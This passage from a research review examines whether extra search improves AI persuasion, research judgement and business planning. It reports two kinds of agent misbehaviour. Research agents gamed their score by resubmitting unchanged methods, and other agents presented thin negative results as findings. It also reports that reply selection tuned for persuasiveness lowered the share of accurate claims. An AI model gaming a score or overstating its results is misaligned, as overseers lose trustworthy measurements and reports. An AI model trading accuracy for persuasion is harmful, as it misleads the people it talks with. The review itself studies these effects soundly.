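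This score is available within minutes, unlike the outcome of a long-range forecast, but each measurement requires another conversation with a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid participants about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, or about £2.80 per measurement. Single measurements are also noisy. With roughly a thousand conversations for each group of human persuaders, the researchers could estimate the difference between that group and AI only to within about 1.5 points either way. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about nine times as many conversations.

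A company or campaign with a large live audience could measure how persuasive replies are more easily than researchers can, but a search during a conversation still has to score candidate replies by estimating their effect instead of measuring it.

### Best-of-12 at every turn

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of such a scorer. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

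The researchers gathered 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to change someone's mind, along with the person's attitude ratings from before and after. They used these to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model that predicted, from the conversation so far, how much the person's attitude would shift. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This repeated for up to ten turns.

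This method is best-of-N repeated at every turn, since the model that writes the replies stays the same. The researchers call it post-training because they had to train the reward model. People reported their own attitudes at the end, so the measured gain can't come from the reward model overrating the replies it chose.

These are the average effects of selection and of the other changes they tested:

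| Change | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reply selection, open models | +2.32 |
| Reply selection, frontier models | +0.63 |
| Ten times more compute in training | +1.59 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |

For comparison, conversations in which the model was only told to be persuasive moved attitudes by 8.34 points. The fine-tuning effect is small enough that it could be due to chance. The figure for training compute is a trend across many models, and it was not reliable among models that their developers had post-trained.

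The open models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Selection raised the smaller model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which put it level with the older GPT-4o. If the two models were weighted equally in the average gain of 2.32 points, the larger one gained roughly one to two points.

The frontier group included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, as well as the older GPT-3.5. Selecting among replies changed these models' persuasive effect by −0.08 points in the second experiment and +0.80 in the third. The third experiment's larger pool explains little of that difference, since the best-of-N formula predicts only about 15% more gain from 20 candidates than from 12. The second experiment was less precise, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so both results are compatible with a true gain of around 0.6.

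Fine-tuning looked more useful in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), but that study started with a much less persuasive model. In it, 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political questions. A Llama model trained on conspiracy websites became 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive after further training on good arguments. Training it again on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added only 0.03, though with about 167 people per group the experiment could have missed a gain of 0.2. GPT-4's texts persuaded people no more than a neutral text did, so the test may not have been very sensitive.

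### Why frontier models gained less

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that frontier models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. This corresponds to a smaller σ in the best-of-N formula. Dividing each gain by the expected maximum of N standard normal draws gives ρσ, which is about 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 for the frontier models in the third experiment.

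The product alone can't show whether a low σ or a low ρ explains the result. The reward model may have been good at rejecting a weak Llama reply but poor at ranking twenty competent ones. But it was trained on GPT-4o's own conversations, so it should have been most accurate on GPT-4o's replies. Measuring how much the candidates differed in persuasiveness would settle the question, but would take an enormous number of conversations.

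The formula also predicts that choosing from 1,000 candidates at every turn would raise the frontier gain from 0.80 to about 1.4 points, if the gains from separate turns add up and the reward model's errors do not dominate the selection. The prompt to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points without any search.

That prompt also shows that a search might find more variety among replies that use different strategies. The researchers randomly gave each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling or appealing to moral values. All the candidates in a conversation followed the same strategy, so the reward model could choose among stories but not between a story and a list of facts. The researchers therefore think their result is probably a lower bound on what selection can do. Some strategies did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive, so a pool that mixed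 strategies would have varied more. Part of the gain would then come from picking the factual replies, which a prompt can achieve with less computation.

Selection raised the number of checkable claims per conversation by 1.15 for the open models and 0.32 for the frontier models in the third experiment. Across the different strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the additional claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that the open models gained, so the reward model must have favoured other qualities too. Accuracy was not one of them, since the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

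An older chatbot, which asks for charitable donations, had a similar problem with its pool of candidate replies. *Refine and Imitate* (2020) reports that filtering the candidates alone "doesn't improve the model much". People gave more, $0.53 on average, when the researchers also used reinforcement learning to improve the candidates and human examples to guide the choice.

### Planning against a simulated person

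A system can plan ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation instead of scoring single replies. In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) had ChatGPT persuade people to give to Save the Children. Before each reply, ChatGPT considered possible moves, played both sides of the conversation that might follow, and estimated whether the simulated person would donate.

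With 5 simulations per reply, ChatGPT as judge preferred the planned reply to an unplanned one 50.7% of the time, about what chance would give. With 50 simulations it did so 59.3% of the time, but each reply took about twelve minutes. The same model wrote the replies, simulated the listener and judged the result, so the researchers also ran a test with people. The 40 who talked to the planning system reported an average donation probability of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the 35 who talked to plain ChatGPT. Answers varied so much that this gap could easily be due to chance, although people did rate the planning system's arguments as stronger.

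*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) reports a larger human test, which predates chatbots of this kind. The system chose from a prepared stock of arguments about university fees. One version planned each move by running 1,000 simulations, using a model of what the user was likely to believe and care about, and was tested on 126 people. The other picked a relevant counterargument at random and was tested on 119. Only the planning version produced a statistically clear change in belief, but the paper calls the difference between the two "rather modest". This is weak support for planning because random choice is an easy baseline to beat.

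Longer reasoning has had mixed results in tests where models try to persuade other models. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to talk another model out of a correct answer to an exam question. Turning on the persuader's thinking while hiding it from the listener changed the success rate by −8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. The researchers suspect that thinking sometimes led the persuader to include conflicting points in its message.

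Showing the thoughts to the listener raised the success rate by about 21 points on average, but the reasoning itself did not seem to be the main cause. In a follow-up, the success rate was 46.3% without the thoughts and 65.8% with them. It was 62.3% when the thoughts were replaced with meaningless padding of the same length, and 70.9% when they were replaced with the conclusion repeated over and over. A search that used such a listener to score replies would therefore end up selecting for padding.

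In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained small models to persuade a simulated listener, and the gains carried over to other simulated listeners. It is less certain that they would carry over to people. The paper cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of persuasiveness did not correlate well with human judgements. This uncertainty is a serious problem for planning, because simulated listeners are the obvious easy way to score replies.

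Another kind of scaffold adds a second AI agent to the conversation, which changes its mind in front of the user. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), the most persuasive version, which began with an icebreaker, shifted people's views on eating habits by about 0.27 points more than a version without the second agent, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the second agent refused to be persuaded, people's views shifted less than they did without one.

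Persuading people may not require much planning. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game in which a persuader must get a target to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and holding back others. The first target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see what the bot knew and wanted. When it had to find out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. But when the targets were people, o3 beat the human persuaders, most clearly when it could see the target's information. People evidently respond to things other than a well-planned sequence of disclosures, so better planning can add less. The experiment did not vary how long o3 reasoned, so it did not measure how much less.

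### Experts against AI

How persuasive AI is without reply selection is clearest from the four experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, which cover 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaders were frontier models with a prompt to provide information. In the first three experiments, they and several groups of people argued for the same ten British policy positions by text:

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
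|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

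The tournament also selected persuaders, with real people as the scorers. It took 9,475 conversations to pick roughly the top tenth of 1,154 contestants, who then moved attitudes by 2.5 points more than random members of the public did. Some of that difference may reflect their extra practice and higher pay.

AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies. Normally it sent 294 words per reply after less than a second, while the debaters sent 54 words after about 95 seconds. Held to roughly the debaters' pace and length, AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of zero, plus or minus about 1.7 points. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than word count did. So although longer replies use more computation, the advantage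 seems to come from giving people more information rather than searching for better wording. The chat rules may also have slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. By these estimates, AI was more than three times as effective, though the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 pence.

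### Is there a limit to how far people can be persuaded?

If there is a limit to how much people can be persuaded, every good reply will have about the same effect and no scorer can find a better one. In the best-of-N formula, this limit has the same effect as a model that always writes similar replies, because σ is small in both cases. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues note that influential theories of communication predict hard psychological limits on persuasion.

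The researchers' own data suggest that the frontier models had not reached a limit on how far the audience could be persuaded. The researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations predicted to be the most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and other settings used. These moved attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Participants like these could therefore be persuaded considerably more than most frontier models were persuading them, yet selecting among replies added only 0.63 points. This small gain is better explained by a lack of variety in the pool of replies, or by the reward model's difficulty in ranking them, than by a limit in the audience.

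Persuasion has some unavoidable limits. Someone who already rates a statement at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, and AI's lead over human persuaders in the 2026 experiments was smaller among people who already agreed. But even among people who started out opposed, AI persuaded 48%, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 52% a better argument would have persuaded.

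People may run out of attention before they stop being persuadable. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. An increase from 12 to 37 claims was associated with a gain of about 4 points, so another 4 would take more than 100 claims. The AI was already sending about 1,900 words per conversation, and three times as many would be a lot to read in 15 minutes, even for a paid participant. Outside a paid study, few people may want to argue about policy with a chatbot for that long.

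Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A reward model trained on ratings from the end of a conversation can't identify which replies people will still find convincing months later. Training one to do so would require waiting months for each measurement.

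## Does search improve judgement about what research to do?

Extra search gives language models more research ideas, but there is little evidence that it helps them recognise which ones are worth pursuing. Search works much better when the research has a measurable target. In 2026, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 could score every attempt on benchmarks, and they found training methods that beat experienced researchers' proposals. Other agents running the same model made little progress on two open-ended questions.

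Research involves at least three abilities: producing ideas, ranking them, and carrying them out. A system may be good at one and poor at another, so it helps to look at each separately.

### Four thousand ideas per topic

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reported the first direct test of scaling up idea generation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research, such as reducing social bias or improving factual accuracy. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting a model, because such ideas need few resources to test. Each request included ten relevant papers, the titles of the earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat those ideas.

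To find duplicates, the researchers turned each idea into a vector and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8, a cutoff they chose after reading sample pairs. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were distinct. The share of new ideas fell with each batch and the number of distinct ideas levelled off, so another 4,000 would have added few.

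Poor ranking can lower the quality of the chosen idea far more than duplication does. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 200 distinct ideas should be about 2.75 standard deviations above average, compared with about 3.6 for the best of 4,000.

Claude also ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs over a five-round tournament. Si and colleagues had first tested this ranker on about 1,200 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which they rewrote as proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. It did worse on the study's own ideas. Of those that expert reviewers placed in the top or bottom quarter, Claude put 53.3% in the correct half, where guessing would give 50%. The experts also agreed little with each other, as one half of the reviewers matched the other half's ratings 56.1% of the time.

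Conference papers may be easier to rank because their authors have already run the experiments and refined the method, and a paper rewritten as a proposal may still show signs of that work.

In the best-of-N formula, 53.3% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.07. Choosing among 200 ideas would then gain about 0.2 standard deviations out of a possible 2.75. The test covered at most about 75 ideas, so the true ρ could be zero or as high as 0.3.

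One of the researchers also picked ideas by hand from the same pool, and only 17 of those 49 picks matched Claude's. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the hand-picked ideas an average overall score of 5.32, Claude's picks 4.83, and human experts' ideas 4.69. The gap between the hand-picked ideas and Claude's picks is about as large as its margin of error, so it only suggests that the pool contained better ideas than Claude found. Reviewers rated both sets of AI ideas as clearly more novel than the human ones.

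### After a hundred hours of work

A reviewer's opinion of a proposal is only a prediction. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each received a random idea on a topic of their choice, without knowing whether it came from AI (24 ideas) or a human expert (19). They spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

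These are the average scores out of ten, before and after the ideas were put into practice:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four measures when judged as proposals, but lower on all four once the projects were finished. Scores fell more for AI ideas than for human ideas, and that difference is statistically significant on every measure. The gap between the finished projects is not significant when each project counts once, so the study doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse.

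Chance may explain part of why the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell further than the human ideas' scores. The 24 AI ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all human ideas. If those differences were noise in the first reviews, new reviews would have lowered the AI average and raised the human one even if nobody had run an experiment. This could account for at most about 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between the two falls.

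Changes during the projects explain little of the gap. The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups. In six AI projects, they used automatic scoring instead of the planned study with human raters. In at least one of these, the human study had been a major reason for reviewers' excitement. But leaving out all six projects did not change the conclusions.

The information available to reviewers made more difference. Reviewers of proposals often scored them on the assumption that the method would work, while reviewers of finished papers had the results. One AI idea, called Empathetic Cascading Networks, did little better than a basic prompt for empathy. Other projects lacked comparisons with established methods or cost a lot to run, problems that reviewers had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

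### What a proposal can't show

If experts could recognise good ideas from proposals, the ideas they rated highly should have done better in practice. The correlation between overall scores for the proposals and for the completed projects was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ones. For excitement scores, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32. With so few projects, the margin of error on each correlation is at least 0.4, but the results still rule out a strong positive relationship for the AI ideas' overall scores.

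A reward model trained to reproduce the experts' ratings of proposals would have the same weakness. One that predicted the results directly might do better, but its ρ could not exceed the square root of the share of variation in final quality explained by everything known before the experiment, from the proposal and earlier research. If that share is 10%, ρ can be at most 0.32, and choosing among 200 ideas gains at most about 0.9 standard deviations.

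More reasoning about a proposal can bring a scorer closer to the best accuracy the existing evidence allows, but going beyond that requires new evidence, such as a small pilot experiment.

### Predicting which idea will win

It is possible to predict research outcomes more accurately than human experts do. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which method had won on more benchmarks, and gave it a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time.

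The researchers also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs. The system got 29 right, while majority votes among five experts got 22 right, slightly fewer than expected from guessing. Each expert spent about nine minutes per pair and had no results to look up. With only 45 pairs, the size of the system's lead is uncertain.

Longer reasoning did not produce this ability. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better. Training GPT-4.1 on the outcomes alone raised its score to 77%. When the team instead trained it to reason first, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers, it scored only 48%. They suspect the reasoning was often unsound even when the answer was right.

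The untrained models may have more skill than these scores suggest, because the team asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and marked inconsistent answers as wrong. On a sample of 600 pairs, untrained GPT-4.1 also scored higher with summaries of whole related papers (53%) than with their abstracts (39%).

A model might do well on this task just by favouring the newer idea, because authors tend to publish new methods that beat older ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether or not the newer idea had won.

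A more demanding test used 35 ideas, some of them written by AI, that researchers had carried out but not yet published. Accuracy was 63.6%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4. With that ρ, choosing among 200 ideas would gain about 1.1 standard deviations, several times as much as Claude's ranking in the 2024 study implies. But the test was small, and it measured success on benchmarks, which a method can achieve even if the problem it addresses hardly matters.

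*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models match or beat frontier models at a similar task. The researchers propose using them as reward models for AI agents but haven't yet measured whether this leads to better research.

### More reasoning, more ideas

Longer reasoning seems to help models produce ideas. For *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) wrote 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force of nature. Each model kept suggesting ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of valid ideas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas per question without extended thinking and between 31 and 35 with it.

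Larger reasoning budgets did not keep raising the score. Claude scored highest with a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens, of which it used about 6,000. With limits of 32,000 and 64,000, it used about 5,000 and scored slightly lower. OpenAI's o3 scored about 25 at low, medium and high effort, but it used similar numbers of tokens at all three, so its scores are weak evidence about the effect of much longer reasoning.

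Combining models sometimes did better still. In the best system, five models each proposed an idea for the next step and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose one. However, a mixture of the top models from five different companies did worse than the best single model, so variety alone did not guarantee better results.

To count as valid, an idea needed a coherence score of only 15 out of 100 from another language model, and nobody tested the ideas. The benchmark therefore measures how long a model can avoid repeating itself while still making some sense. Repetition was a problem in the 2024 study. But if average quality stays the same, then by the best-of-N formula, going from 18 ideas to 35 raises the best one only from about 1.8 to 2.1 standard deviations above average.

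### Hypotheses that compete in a tournament

Google's Co-Scientist, a scaffold of agents built on the model Gemini, ranks its own hypotheses and builds on those that rank highest (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). Some agents propose hypotheses and check them against the literature, while others compare them in simulated debates and rewrite them. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess, which rises with each win and falls with each loss.

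Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses rose as it spent more compute, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, its ratings eventually exceeded those of other AI models and of the experts' best guesses.

But the system rates the hypotheses through its own comparisons, and those comparisons also influence the hypotheses it writes next, so a rising Elo rating doesn't prove that the later hypotheses are better science.

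The outside evidence is encouraging but more limited. In a blind comparison of AI systems' answers on 11 biomedical problems, experts preferred Co-Scientist's. Laboratory experiments supported several of its proposals, including drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia. Its explanation of how a type of mobile DNA spreads among bacteria matched what the researchers who posed the question had already discovered but not yet published.

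So Co-Scientist can produce good hypotheses, but these tests don't show that longer runs produced better ones. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to test early and late hypotheses from the same run without knowing which were which. Experts also took part in all three laboratory projects, so the system did not do all the selection itself.

### Six days on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed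 the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own initial ones, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents dropped their more ambitious ideas after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data, and then presented the negative results as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals for detecting changed data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

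The agents did have a scorer, a separate AI reviewer that read their drafts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections that human reviewers later did. Its verdict was roughly right, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again in a new direction.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may judge research better than they produce it. But both papers under review were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewer was also too generous, usually recommending a "weak reject", and it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones.

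More reasoning helped somewhat, since agents in earlier trial runs without it wrote worse papers and skimmed the literature. But the agents may not have used extra compute well, since both main runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent. When the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold, the agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days and still ran experiments too small to settle the question.

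Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The task required a paper, which may have led the agents to write up a failure instead of reporting that they had no answer.

### The same model with a measurable target

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also used Claude Opus 4.8, but gave the agents a score to improve. Five agents worked in parallel on one problem at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score, and shared the result with the others. They could continue for up to 48 hours.

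The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how far the method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They then took the geometric mean of these figures, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall, even if it closed 40% of the gap on two others. A separate check ruled out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

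Scores rose on all ten problems. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not revise their methods after seeing results. The agents' score is also overstated because it was the highest of roughly 150.

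However, at least some of the improvement was real rather than lucky scoring. For every problem, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then tested the methods in simulated conversations that had not been used to choose them, and found improvement on almost every problem.

The agents' scores rose while the variety of their methods stayed flat or fell slightly, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. Starting from a human researcher's idea gave no clear advantage. Fast and fairly reliable scoring seems to have made up for narrow ideas and imperfect judgement, because the agents could try each method and build on what worked.

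When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score.

This contrast suggests that a good scorer makes a large difference, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. Improving on an untrained model is easier than satisfying a conference referee. People had also already decided which problems mattered and how to measure them, which is a large part of research judgement. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

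### No scaffold is best everywhere

A better scaffold might have helped with the open-ended questions. After their trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve their scaffold, but the model overreacted to single results and did not fix the main problems.

Choosing a scaffold is difficult even when a program can score every answer exactly. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search scaffolds on three maths problems, including packing circles into a space, using four models. Every scaffold had the same number of attempts at a given problem with a given model, and the study used more than 3.1 million attempts in total.

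The simplest scaffold generated several variations on the best program so far, kept the best result and repeated. Other scaffolds kept a larger archive of programs, sometimes returned to weaker ones, or ran several searches side by side. None was reliably best across the 12 combinations. Returning to weaker programs helped in some cases and hurt in others. Versions of OpenEvolve, a more elaborate system, generally did worse than simpler alternatives.

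A more successful approach was to start several scaffolds, stop the ones with poor early scores, and give their remaining attempts to the others. This worked better than choosing one scaffold at random, because early scores predicted final ones. One scaffold's failure in open-ended research doesn't show that others would fail. But there is no comparably reliable early score there, so finding a better scaffold may require running whole projects and asking experts to judge the results.

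## Does search improve strategic plans outside games?

Few studies have measured how much extra search improves strategic plans outside games. In simulated businesses, adding memory to a fixed model has raised its final balance by roughly 20% to 80%, while other scaffold changes have helped some models and hurt others. Research on war games and on advice to real entrepreneurs has mostly focused on other questions.

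Strategic planning means choosing a course of action over months or years against others who respond. In *FM-Bench* (2026), a language model manages a football club for 20 simulated years against rivals who adapt to what it does, so "a winning move decays with use".

### Go and Diplomacy

A Go program tries a move, then a reply, and continues for several moves before estimating who is ahead. It repeats this many times, focusing on the moves that have turned out best so far. The rules determine exactly which position follows each move, so the program has a perfect simulator, and the final result gives it a score to learn from. The opponent is also fairly easy to handle because one player's gain is the other's loss. The program can assume the strongest reply, and a weaker reply only helps it.

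That assumption fails in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. Meta's system Cicero (2022) reached human-level play by combining a language model with a separate planner. The planner used a model trained on human games to predict the other players' moves, taking into account the conversation so far. It then compared its own options using the exact rules and a learned estimate of each position's strength. The language model turned the chosen plan into messages.

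*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites Cicero as evidence that language models can handle negotiation and long-term planning. But Cicero's planner relied on a rulebook and a large stock of past games, so its success is weak evidence of how well models plan without them. A company entering a new market has no rulebook and few comparable cases to learn from, and it may wait years to see the result.

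### One run without a replay

Simulated businesses fall somewhere in between, because the researchers have a simulator but the model they are testing can't rewind it. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million, and scored them on their final cash balance. Each model had three runs, and only three models ever finished with more than they started with. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.6 million.

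A simple program with fixed rules made $15.8 million. It set prices once, spent a constant amount on one group of customers and adjusted server capacity to demand. The researchers chose its settings by running 24 combinations through the whole simulation and keeping the best, which is best-of-24 with a perfect scorer. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the researchers searched on the same random seed that they used for the final score, and the program was given the best advertising channel, which the models had to find. One other combination gave the same result, and the researchers don't report how the remaining 22 did, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the search. Still, it suggests that a simple planner can do well if it can test its plans on the same simulation run that determines its score.

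The models' results varied widely across runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Keeping the best of three runs would help a lot, but a real founder can run the company only once.

The strongest models partly made up for this by writing their own small simulators. Late in its best run, Fable 5 used rates it had just measured to write a program that projected cash over the last five weeks if 90%, 85%, 65% or 40% of customers renewed. Projections like this are easy to check within weeks. The program did not cover how a rival might respond next year, which is much harder to predict.

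### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

Three of these benchmarks, *CEO-Bench*, *YC-Bench* and *EcoGym* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026), include tests that changed the scaffold or the reasoning while keeping the model fixed. In *YC-Bench*, a model runs a start-up for a simulated year, and about a third of its clients secretly increase the amount of work after it accepts a job. *EcoGym* includes a vending business scored by net worth and a content platform scored by average daily users.

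| Benchmark | Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoGym, platform | Thinking switched on | Gemini 3 Flash | 1,194 → 1,396 |
| EcoGym, vending | Memory added (four types) | Gemini 3 Flash | 5,676 → 7,360 to 10,099 |
| EcoGym, vending | Memory added (four types) | Gemini 3 Pro | 11,282 → 13,679 to 18,939 |
| YC-Bench | 30 turns of history instead of 20 | GPT-5.4 Mini | +123% |
| YC-Bench | 30 turns of history instead of 20 | Gemini 3 Flash | +27% |
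| YC-Bench | 30 turns of history instead of 20 | GPT-5.4 | Worse |
| CEO-Bench | Claude Code instead of a minimal scaffold | Claude Fable 5 | Worse |
| CEO-Bench | Codex instead of a minimal scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Worse |

The memory gains are large, and even the smallest exceeded the standard deviation between runs without memory, which was about 630 for Flash and 1,040 for Pro. However, *EcoGym* gives no spread for the runs with memory, and one type of memory made Pro worse in a third environment. The gains may also have little to do with better planning. The models could see only their last 128 steps of more than a thousand, so memory restored facts they had lost. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a memory scaffold helped none of ten models on long tasks and hurt six of them.

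The thinking result is the only direct test of longer reasoning here, and it is weak evidence. Flash's score with thinking exactly matches Gemini 3 Pro's score in the paper's main results, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The paper reports that Pro also improved. *CEO-Bench* ran every model at its maximum reasoning effort, so it can't show how the models would have scored with less reasoning.

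In *YC-Bench*, giving models more history soon stopped helping, and all four models tested did worse once they kept more than 20 or 30 turns. In *CEO-Bench*, models took fewer turns per simulated day under Claude Code and Codex, and Chen, Narasimhan and Liu suspect that instructions written for software engineering were the cause.

None of the changes in the table had a model draft several strategies and choose between them. The gain from that kind of search in simulated businesses is therefore unmeasured, and could be large or small.

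A better plan may not help a model that doesn't follow its plans. In one *YC-Bench* run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline and a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them.

Noise makes small gains hard to detect. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) ran each model five times, and even the top models sometimes failed to sell a single item. *AgenticSTS* (2026) varied the scaffold in a game and found 3 wins in 10 without scaffolding and 6 in 10 with a library of skills, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.37). Reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 60% would take about 40 games per setting. Fable 5's best run on *CEO-Bench* cost $265, so 40 runs in each of two settings would cost about $21,000 at that price.

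### War games

In Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' *CoffeeBench* (2026), six language-model agents run the farmers, roasters and retailers of a coffee supply chain and negotiate with each other for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. This ranking doesn't show how much either model would gain from more search.

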